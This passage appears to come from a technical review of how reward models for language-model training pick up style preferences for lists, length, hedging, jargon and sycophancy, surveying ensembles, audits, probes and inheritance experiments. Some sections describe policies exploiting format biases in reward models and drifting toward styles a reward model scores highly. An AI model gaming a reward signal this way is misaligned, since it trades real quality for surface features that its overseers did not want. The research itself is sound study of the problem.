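This account assumes that each answer has a true quality. That is reasonable if raters have compared lists with paragraphs and split evenly, because the correct bonus for a list is then about zero, and any other bonus is an error that an ensemble might reduce. But if raters have never compared them, their choices don't determine which bonus is correct. Disagreement among the ensemble's models about lists then means that evidence is missing, and a developer who treats it as a sign that lists are bad is choosing for the raters.

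Agreement among reward models isn't evidence that raters expressed a preference. For example, lists may have no effect on the scores of five reward models because their training method started that effect at zero in each model.

Averaging can still reduce an arbitrary preference, but only if the members' leftover weights are largely independent and centred on zero. Suppose list bonuses vary between reward models with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the share of responses that are lists when the ensemble's bonus is one standard deviation below or above its average, again with β = 0.2 and a reference policy that produces lists 8 per cent of the time.

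| Ensemble | Average bonus | Standard deviation of the mean | Share of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.7% to 51% |
| Five, independent | 0 | 0.22 | 3% to 21% |
| Five, correlation 0.6 | 0 | 0.41 | 1% to 41% |
| Five, independent | 0.3 | 0.22 | 11% to 54% |

Averaging five independent reward models whose bonuses for lists are centred on zero greatly narrows the range of results, but correlation between the models removes most of that benefit. An average bonus of 0.3 is worse in one respect, because adding more models would only make the result more predictable. An unlimited ensemble would produce 28 per cent lists, a figure nobody would have chosen.

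Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are unlikely to have independent leanings that average to zero, because they all inherit the leaning of the same base model. Mixing Llama, Gemma and Qwen should make the leanings more independent, but there is no reason to expect their average to be zero. The families also share some leanings, such as favouring common words. An ensemble of different families is probably better than one of different seeds, but its average leaning still depends on which base models are available.

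### Caution and the reference policy

Developers could instead let the policy change its style only when the reward models agree. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) develop a version of this idea in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. For each reward model in a family, they calculate the margin by which the policy's average score exceeds the reference policy's, which also cancels the prompt constants. They then look for the policy with the largest worst-case margin across the family, after subtracting the usual KL penalty.

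When this is applied to the five reward models with list bonuses from −0.2 to 0.8, the safest choice is to leave lists at exactly 8 per cent. If the policy writes more lists than before, the model with the negative bonus scores it below the reference, and if it writes fewer, the models with positive bonuses do. Taking the minimum of the five scores gave 3 per cent because that method compares each list with prose, not the new policy with the old one.

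Fisch and colleagues recognise that a family of reward models that is too small may contain no good one, but a family that is too varied will penalise almost any change and keep the policy close to the reference. When the comparison data leave a style undetermined, staying close to the reference means keeping an earlier model's habits. Those habits came from pretraining and instruction tuning, and the raters in the comparison dataset never chose them either. Keeping them may still be sensible if users know and like the earlier model, but that justification requires separate evidence.

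Their practical method, a form of distillation, trains the policy so that its implicit reward, as defined in direct preference optimisation, reproduces the score gaps of an explicit reward model. One motivation is that direct preference optimisation can fail badly when data are sparse. They prove that, in a simplified setting where no answer appears in more than one pair, direct preference optimisation can reach its lowest possible loss while moving nearly all probability to answers outside the dataset. An explicit reward model limits this failure, but its score gaps are arbitrary for a style that no pair compares.

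To study length bias, they built training sets from TL;DR in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. From each set they drew five subsets with different win rates for longer summaries and trained a reward model on each, so that the models would reward length to different degrees. Their methods beat direct preference optimisation by a significant margin on biased data and roughly matched it on unbiased data.

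This works because length varies within the pairs and the team already knew to look at it. Resampling can't produce a similar family of models for lists if both responses in every pair are paragraphs, because none of the five subsets would compare a list with a paragraph. The ensemble's members would then differ only in their seeds or base models. Adding rewritten pairs that differ in a single feature, or removing the feature from a reward model's internal representation, would avoid that limit, but both methods require someone to identify the feature first.

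Banerjee and colleagues multiply the penalty for moving away from the reference policy on each answer by the variance of the reward models' scores for that answer, so the policy can change more freely where the models agree. In a small simulation with three possible answers, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39 to 0.15 per cent. They also trained eighty language-model policies with the method and eighty without it, and the scores of those trained with it varied less.

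Their theory assumes that a reward model's errors on different answers are independent and average zero. A leftover bonus for lists breaks the independence assumption because it raises the score of every list at once. The method also turns uncertainty about lists into a mild preference for prose. If lists and prose have the same average score but the scores for lists have twice the variance, the ideal share of lists under their objective falls from 8 to about 5 per cent. This happens because the objective rewards making an answer rarer, and does so more strongly when the models disagree about that answer.

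### Asking raters to settle the disagreement

If reward models disagree where evidence is missing, developers could collect that evidence by asking raters to judge the pairs on which the models disagree most, a form of active learning. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on TL;DR and found that it worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

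In one study, researchers fine-tuned copies of a 417-million-parameter language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and a different sample of the comparisons. At each step they drew 16 pairs at random from a pool of about 93,000 and used a selection method to choose one for training, up to a total of 4,096. One method chose the pairs on which the ensemble members disagreed most. Another followed the preferences of a randomly picked member, and a third chose the pairs on which a single model, with no ensemble, was least confident. None of the methods led to significantly higher test accuracy than random selection.

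To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the data and used it as an artificial rater whose exact choice probabilities they knew. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, the largest ensemble. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found support for this suspicion using ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, but they measured the quality of the chosen answers and did not repeat the active-learning test.

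The negative result is weaker evidence about undetermined styles than it may seem. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs. If those pairs rarely compare a format, learning its value wouldn't improve a reward model's accuracy much. Their methods could also choose only from existing pairs. They note that writing new pairs might be more informative, and it is the only option when the existing pairs lack a style.

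A better test would start with answers that a policy can write but raters haven't compared. The developers would find a format on which the reward models disagree, write matched answers with and without it, and ask raters which they prefer. If the format is a list, a few hundred pairs could give a fairly precise estimate of how much raters favor lists on average. Testing only formats on which the models disagree would miss any preference they all share, so some pairs should cover formats on which they agree.

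### Keeping more than one style

All the methods described so far try to settle on one reward or one cautious compromise. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy should respond to uncertainty about the reward by producing varied answers. The paper treats the reward as a distribution over several reward functions. During training, the policy writes n answers, and each reward function gives credit according to the best one.

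Suppose one reward model scores lists higher and another, equally likely to be right, scores paragraphs higher. Their average scores the two formats equally, so ordinary reinforcement learning on that average doesn't push the policy toward either one. If the policy instead writes two answers at a time, each independently a list with probability q, the pair includes a list, as the first model favors, with probability 1 − (1 − q)², and a paragraph, as the second favors, with probability 1 − q². The average of these two probabilities is highest when q is one half, so the best policy writes each format half the time.

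GX-Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for reward functions that each accept a single answer. If four in five reward models accept only lists, sets of two answers lead to 80 per cent lists, while sets of five lead to about 59 per cent. Larger sets give the minority more weight because a set of five needs only one list to be accepted by every model in the majority.

In one experiment on length, a feature of style, researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. The new method produced answers in all four ranges and was equally accurate.

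They also trained Gemma 2B with eight simulated judges, of whom six, three or only one had the right answer to each problem. The method coped better with wrong judges than ordinary reinforcement learning, taking the minimum or subtracting the standard deviation. On a separate set of competition problems, they measured the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. This measure favours a policy that tries different answers, and someone who reads only one reply wouldn't get the same benefit.

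The researchers wrote the length rewards by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how an ensemble trained on human comparisons would behave. The method could preserve variety only if the members of such an ensemble disagreed about style, and five reward models that all favour lists would still produce lists. Even then, the mix would depend on how many members favoured each format. If four seeds out of five favoured lists, the resulting 80 per cent share of lists would have no more support from raters than the reference policy's 8 per cent. But a policy that writes both formats is more useful for collecting the missing evidence, because it can give raters a list and a paragraph to compare.

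## Audits of released reward models on length, format and style

Developers who have written a matched list and paragraph can show them to raters or score them with any publicly available reward model. To audit a reward model, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the content as close to fixed as they can, and compare the scores of the two versions. For the short-prose assistant, an audit would estimate the list bonus w directly.

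Keeping the content fixed is difficult because a language model usually does the rewriting and may change more than it was asked to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) partly address this by rewriting twice. To test jargon, for example, they have GPT-4o add technical terms to an answer, then remove them from the result. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any general habits of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both.

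Released reward models usually differ in their training comparisons, base model and training method all at once. If one favours long answers and another favours short ones, their raters may have wanted different things, so divergence between released models is not by itself evidence of underspecification. To explain it, researchers need the comparisons the models learned from, or at least models that share some of these features.

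### Length in school mathematics

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers used the same training procedure on different base models. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, as is one of the Skywork models. The fifth is an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

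One audit tested the effect of length on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, it collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then used a language model to expand the correct one to about 477 words. If a reward model scores only correctness, the original and expanded versions should outscore the incorrect solution equally often.

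| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred to incorrect | Long correct solution preferred to incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model favors long solutions but doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. The four newer models penalize length and often score a wrong answer above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the older preference for length. Some of the penalty might also be justified, because the padding could have introduced mistakes and the study doesn't describe checking for them.

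The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B lose 25 and 7.5 points when the correct solution gets longer. The three Skywork models, which have different bases, lose between 7.5 and 13.9. This fits the idea that the penalty is a bias learned mainly from the training data, but there are too few models to be sure.

On RewardBench 2, response length correlated positively with score for all five models, from 0.27 for the Llama-based Skywork model to 0.61 for DeBERTa, so the newer models do not penalize length in general. Longer responses to ordinary questions often contain more useful material, whereas the expanded mathematics solutions mostly contain padding. The correlations also mix different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. A single number for "length bias" can therefore be positive or negative, depending on what else changes with length.

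### Hedging and the styles of other models

Fein and colleagues next put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer without changing the answer itself. Adding this hedge to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer at most 5.6 per cent of the time, although a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge.

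On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the Allen Institute's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6 per cent of the time, while the Skywork model with the same base did so only 8.3 per cent of the time. The raters for one model's training data may have liked confident answers more than the raters for the other's, or neither training set may have contained many pairs that differed only in hedging. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't cover the training comparisons.

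The most original part of the study concerns the writing styles of particular language models. For each response y and language model m, the researchers calculated

s_m(y) = log-probability of y under m, divided by the number of bytes in y.

A high value means the text is predictable to m. Some text is predictable to every language model, so they subtracted the median value across nine other models. The difference measures how much more the response resembles m's writing than the other models' writing. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the reward, using 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. The table shows some of the results.

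| Reward model | Qwen 2.5 7B style | Llama 3.1 8B style | Llama 2 7B style | Gemma 2 9B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |

Squaring a rank correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variance in the reward ranks that is associated with the style. Fein and colleagues put this share at about 1 per cent on average and 4 to 16 per cent for individual language models. The largest correlation they list, 0.37, corresponds to 14 per cent.

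This test doesn't hold content fixed. All five reward models give higher scores to text that resembles Qwen 2.5 7B's, possibly because such text is better. Quality is a less convincing explanation when some reward models favor a style and others penalize it, as with Llama 2's, although DeBERTa could just measure quality poorly.

The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models have similar profiles despite their different bases. The one built on Qwen3 8B favours Qwen3 8B's style no more than the Llama-based one does (0.06 against 0.08). In this pair, the shared training procedure seems to matter more than the base, although Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses from their own model family slightly higher.

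### Removing a preference from the model's internal representation

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these preferences without retraining. To build a probe for length, they run long and short versions of correct solutions through the reward model and record the internal features just before the final layer. They subtract the average features of the short versions from those of the long ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. For any new response with features h, they replace h with

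h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component of h along p. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score falls by (w·p)(p·h), the part that depended on this direction. In the small linear model with correctness, length and lists, a probe pointing exactly along the list feature would set the list bonus to zero, whatever its value after training. But zero is a default the researchers chose, and raters might have wanted a different value.

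The length probe raised accuracy on long correct solutions from 56 to 76 per cent for the Allen Institute's model and from 71 to 81 per cent for the larger Qwen-based one. The Llama-based Skywork model's gain of about 2 points was not significant. A hedging probe reduced the average accuracy penalty to nearly zero. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, with the length probe and did not change with the hedging probe.

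A probe built from padded mathematics doesn't transfer well to other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, correcting the Allen Institute model with this probe raised its correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44, because reducing the penalty on padding also strengthened the model's general bias towards long responses.

For best-of-64 selection on everyday instructions, the researchers therefore built a new probe from the longest and shortest responses to other everyday instructions. The average size of the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a comparison that adjusts for length, the corrected selection beat the uncorrected one with four of the five reward models and lost with the Allen Institute's model.

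This method worked less well on agreement with the user. The researchers added a suggested answer to each question and tried to remove the direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often the larger Qwen-based model favoured a user's wrong suggestion, where it was otherwise right, from 36.5 to 16 per cent. But where the model was otherwise wrong and the user was right, its agreement also fell, from 57 to 16.8 per cent. The correction had removed useful information about when to agree with the user.

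Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model styles as resistant to correction, but on weaker evidence. They trained a simple classifier to tell the styles apart using the reward models' internal features. It scored between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and removing one direction from the features lowered that to between 0.53 and 0.62. Length showed a similar fall. This doesn't establish that correcting for style would work, because style is hard to separate from content. But the paper reports no test of how the reward scores change when the style direction is removed.

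### Tracing a preference back to the comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to explaining the source of such preferences, because they examined the training data as well as the models. They tested length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy on four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork comparisons. For each feature, they made 100 matched pairs and had three people judge every pair.

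Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the version with more of a given feature higher. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of the human judges. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, against 33.7 per cent for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, against 20.9 per cent for people.

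Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent and exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, two judges choosing independently at these overall rates would disagree on 48.5 per cent of pairs, so the reward models' choices were essentially useless for predicting people's. For sycophancy, reward models and people had similar overall rates but still disagreed on 40.6 per cent of pairs, so a reward model can match people's average preference and still favour different answers.

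The team then labelled the features of both responses in 2,500 training comparisons. Where only one response was structured, it was the preferred response in 65.5 per cent of pairs. Where only one contained jargon, it was preferred in 54.4 per cent.

Distinguishing a learned bias from an undetermined dimension requires these counts. If a dataset has many mixed pairs and the choices in them lean the same way as the reward model, the model probably learned the preference from the data. If it has almost none, any strong preference must have come from somewhere else. A small share of mixed pairs is enough to rule out the second case. If only 1 per cent of Skywork's roughly 77,000 comparisons were mixed for some feature, the standard error of its weight would be about 0.07, provided that nothing else differed systematically within those pairs.

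Structure is a clear case of a learned bias, which the new judges shared. The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, but this is probably a copying mistake, since both people and reward models could tell the versions apart. Jargon is a less clear case, because the training choices slightly favour it while the new judges strongly preferred answers without it, perhaps because the matched pairs made unnecessary jargon easier to notice.

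Length fits neither description well. Nearly every pair of responses differs in length, so the comparisons provide plenty of evidence about it. But length was related to people's choices in about the same way in the training sample as among the new judges, who usually preferred the shorter version, so the labels don't seem to explain why the reward models chose the longer one 60 per cent of the time.

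The reward models may have been responding to something else that changed in the rewriting. In the paper's example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of short, labelled points. A reward model that had learned to favour structure could pick the vague answer for its layout. Training on other pairs could also have raised the scores of long or vague text through shared features, or the preference could have come from the base models.

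### Adding the missing pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on altered comparisons. For each feature, such as jargon, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and added some ordinary comparisons for structure and jargon.

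| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were statistically clear. So fairly few pairs can substantially change a reward model's preference, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for lists.

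The researchers labeled the new pairs themselves, without asking raters, and always marked the response with the feature as worse. That worked for vagueness and jargon because people dislike both. On structure, the reward models already agreed with people, and the new pairs seem to have made them agree slightly less. The same technique would remove a bonus for lists from the short-prose assistant whether or not users like lists.

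### Creative writing

Readers judge creative writing largely on style, so measures of correctness offer little help. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres. They screened out factual and grammatical errors, and trained annotators scored the remaining texts for creativity and style. Four scalar reward models, the ordinary kind that returns a single number, chose the annotators' preferred text only 52.7 per cent of the time on average.

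Accuracy also varied widely between genres. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, built on Gemma, scored 81.8 per cent on Chinese poetry and 21.7 per cent on English scripts. These differences deserve less weight than their size suggests, because the Chinese poetry set may have been very small. All but one of the published scores for that genre fit a set of just 11 pairs, on which 81.8 per cent would mean 9 correct choices. Random guessing would get at least 9 or at most 2 right about 6.5 per cent of the time.

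The English results may also contain a copying error. Skywork's Gemma-based model has the same scores as AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, in seven of eight genres and in the average, which is unlikely for two such different models. Leaving out both rows raises the mean from 52.7 to 54.7 per cent. One of the remaining models, built on Mistral, reached 62.6 per cent on the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would explain.

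The pairs are less closely matched on length than the description suggests. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, though the medians (962 and 792) were closer. This difference alone would have lowered the accuracy of a reward model that penalised length.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require a reward model that reasons in words before it chooses. Their best model of this kind scored 81.8 per cent in English, but the other two scored 56.8 and 62.5 per cent.

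For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as preferred. A scalar reward model trained on 43,827 such pairs agreed with readers on 78 per cent of 2,480 later pairs. The best general-purpose language model, without special training, agreed on 73 per cent. Training a reward model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent.

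Scalar reward models can evidently learn a good deal about fiction from comparisons of fiction. The near-random results on WritingPreferenceBench may therefore be due more to a lack of such comparisons in training than to the type of model. But upvoters and trained annotators may prefer different qualities. LitBench also doesn't report the accuracy of a scalar reward model before this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

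LitBench also shows how training on unbalanced pairs can make a reward model prefer longer stories. In the initial pairs, the longer story won 65 per cent of the time. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often in both the training and test data. They then trained a small model on 1.03 million unbalanced pairs. Its accuracy levelled off at 70 per cent on the balanced test, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. An unbalanced test would have hidden this problem, because preferring longer stories would have raised the model's score. A similar model trained on the balanced set did better with less than a twentieth of the data.

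The trained reward model was less reliable on stories by language models. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed people the stories with the highest and lowest reward model scores. People chose the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 per cent. This gap is modest for the best and worst of 64, which suggests that comparisons between human writers leave out a fair amount of what a reward model needs to judge machine-written fiction.

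### When the user asks for a style

A fixed preference for lists or brevity works poorly when users want different things. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to the request. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. In a task to define armed robbery, a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

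Each response is therefore right for only one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked the four responses in the same order every time would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best response a quarter of the time. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 70 per cent on pairs and 49 per cent on picking the best response.

The best reward models do respond to requests for a style, but about half the time they still score some other style higher than the requested one. Estimating an average preference for lists more accurately would only partly fix this, because the model has to learn how the value of a list depends on the prompt. A dataset could contain thousands of mixed pairs for lists and still have very few in which the user asked for plain prose. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, however, because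 the labels follow from how language models constructed the test, and people checked only a random fifth of the tasks.

### Larger models and more comparisons

More data and larger models may reduce the problem. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from public forums, and found that reliance on style fell as the data and the models grew. This fits the explanation that some style preferences persist because the relevant comparisons are scarce. Forum posts by many people vary widely in style, so a larger collection should also contain more of the unusual pairs that separate style from substance.

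The audits give only mixed support to the idea that scale reduces these biases. Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter model had a weaker correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 than the 0.6-billion-parameter one (0.30 against 0.47). But it lost 13.9 points to padding in mathematics, while the smaller model lost 11.8. More data can also make a learned bias more certain if the new comparisons have the same imbalance, as with the million unbalanced story pairs. Scale should help most when the additional data contain new kinds of comparison.

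### Which preferences come from missing comparisons

Sensitivity to the order of answer options is the strongest candidate in these audits for a preference that no rater is likely to have wanted. Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers within each question and changed only their order, putting the correct answer first or last. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. On mathematics, the gap between the two orders was 4.4 points for the smallest Skywork model, 7.5 for the larger Qwen-based one and 24.3 for the Llama-based one.

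These three models share a training procedure, and Fein and colleagues note that reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions. The models differ greatly on a feature that their training comparisons probably hardly cover, which is roughly what underspecification predicts. This isn't proof, because nobody counted the relevant training pairs, and each model is a single training run on a different base model.

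Missing comparisons are a poor explanation for reward models' preference for structure and jargon, because the Skywork data includes pairs in which only one response has the feature, and that response is more often preferred. The comparisons also show whether longer responses are preferred, but they may not show how much of the credit belongs to length and how much to useful content, since raters seldom see the same content at two lengths. Newer models tend to penalise padding but score longer responses higher elsewhere, which is consistent with this ambiguity but also with a sensible dislike of padding. The audits measure preferences about hedging and the styles of particular language models, but don't trace them to any data.

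The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* learned from the same comparisons, but Bharadwaj and colleagues report the models' preferences mainly as averages. Separate results for each model, alongside the number of mixed pairs for each feature, would be a much better test. If the models agreed on features with many mixed pairs and disagreed on features with few, missing comparisons would be the most likely cause of the disagreement.

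## Whether language models take on the style preferences of their reward model

An audit may find that a reward model scores lists half a point above equally good paragraphs, but a policy trained against that reward model won't necessarily write more lists. The policy may rarely produce lists for the reward to reinforce, or training may stop before the preference has much effect. Even if lists do become more common, another reward model trained on the same comparisons might have had the same effect. A policy inherits a style from its reward model only if it moves further towards that style than it would have under another, equally accurate reward model.

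### An experiment that would show inheritance

In the experiment for the short-prose assistant, the developers would first train several reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds. They would keep those with the same held-out accuracy and measure each one's list bonus w on matched lists and paragraphs. Next, they would count the lists one starting policy writes on a fixed set of prompts, then train several copies of that policy against each reward model, changing only the seed between copies. After training, they would count each copy's lists on the same prompts.

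The formula for the ideal policy predicts the result. A uniform bonus multiplies the odds of a list by e^(w/β), so

log-odds of a list after training − log-odds before = a + w/β,

where a is the shift that all the reward models cause. If we plot this change against w, the points should fall on a line with slope 1/β.

Suppose two reward models have list bonuses of 0.3 and −0.1, β is 0.2, and the starting policy writes lists 8 per cent of the time. With a = 0, the formula predicts that the trained policies will write lists 28 and 5 per cent of the time, a difference of 2 in log-odds. If they instead write lists 15 and 7 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.85, so they have inherited about 43 per cent of the predicted difference. An equal rise in log-odds under both reward models would be counted in a, not as inheritance.

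Banerjee and colleagues found in eighty GPT-2 runs that policies trained against the same reward can turn out very differently, so each reward model needs several runs.

The starting policy must be the same because its existing behaviour limits a reward's effect. With β = 0.2, a list bonus of 0.5 raises the share of lists from 8 to 51 per cent in one policy but only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent in another. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this dependence by fine-tuning models to make an exact quotation more or less likely before rewarding it with reinforcement learning. In one version, the model first learns to produce the quotation 20 per cent of the time and random film quotations otherwise.

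Equally accurate reward models can also affect a policy by different amounts. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore puts several reward models on a common scale and uses each to train the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model. It finds that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on the policy's own answers matter. This design is close to the one needed here, but the paper studies how good the policies become, not how their style changes.

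Finally, the developers should measure several style features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. If the reward model gives no bonus for lists, the policy might use more bold type instead, which a count of lists alone would miss.

No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. The closest is the T5 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which lists rose to about half of replies under three of five reward models, but they don't describe repeated policy runs for each reward model.

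### Format preferences that reach the policy

Planting a format preference in a reward model is the most direct way to show that a policy can take on that preference. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), biased examples making up less than 1 per cent of the training data can give a reward model a significant format bias. The bias is then easily exploited by best-of-n and by online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers for the reward model to compare. The paper attributes this to an answer's format usually being easier to change than its quality is to improve.

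A planted preference is a bias that the reward model learns from its training data. But optimisation depends only on scores, so a leftover preference that adds the same bonus as consistently across prompts should affect a policy in the same way. Leftover preferences may well be less consistent, because the comparisons did not train the reward model to apply them uniformly.

*RM-Bench* (2024) studies preferences that nobody deliberately introduced. It uses four reward models trained on samples of 60,000 comparisons from different public datasets, and four policies trained against them with the same data and settings. The key measure is how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one that is more detailed or has more formatting. Reward models that did better on this measure produced policies whose evaluation results depended less on length and formatting.

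This pattern is consistent with policies inheriting their reward models' style preferences, but four policies is a small sample. If the two measures were unrelated, they would still rank four policies in the same order one time in 24. The reward models also differed in accuracy on the benchmark, from 52 to 60 per cent, and had learned from different raters' choices. The policies may have acquired biases that were present in the comparisons, and the design cannot separate these from preferences that the comparisons left undetermined.

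### Reward models and policies with the same base model

Malik and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. The table shows five of them. The best-of-16 and reinforcement learning scores come from different sets of tasks, so the last two columns can't be compared. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

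| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets, first model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets, second model | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

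The Llama-based reward models are the best at picking one of 16 answers but barely improve the policy in training. The overtrained Tulu-based model is much less accurate and still improves the policy by about 6 points. The two Llama-based models have the same listed training settings, and their policies differ by 1.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gap of about 5 points between their policies and that of the Tulu-based model trained on the same data is too large to dismiss as chance. It remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a smaller β.

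All 16 candidates in best-of-16 come from the untrained policy, so the Llama-based reward models are evidently good at scoring that policy's ordinary answers. The problem seems to arise with the answers the policy reaches during training, which might drift towards whatever style the reward model scores highly. Reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family, and Fein and colleagues found that their scores also vary with how closely a response resembles particular language models' writing. A Llama-based reward model might therefore have rewarded the policy for sounding like Llama rather than for answering correctly.

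This explanation is untested, but comparing the policies' outputs could settle it. If Llama assigns higher probability to the outputs after reinforcement learning against a Llama-based reward model than after training against a Tulu-based one, the policies have taken on a style from their reward model.

A shared base model could also make inherited style preferences harder to notice. A Tulu-based reward model that favours Tulu's style would strengthen habits the policy already has, so a developer might see nothing unusual. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model rather than download the model itself. Developers who do this will get a reward model that suits their policy, along with any style preferences that come from their own base model.

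### Judges trained on fiction

No program can check whether a policy has improved at creative writing, and much of what readers value in it is style. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used generative reward models to train policies to write stories. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. It provides the same kind of training signal as a reward model that returns a score, but only for pairs of answers.

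The team first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from LitBench. This model, which they call Gold, agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs. Gold then relabelled about 22,000 pairs of human stories, and the team trained smaller judges on its labels. "Answer-Only" judges learned to give a verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first.

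The team then used the judges to train policies by online direct preference optimisation. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training shifted the policy towards the winner. Every ten steps, the team saved a set of stories and used Gold's comparisons to give the policy an Elo rating, as used in chess.

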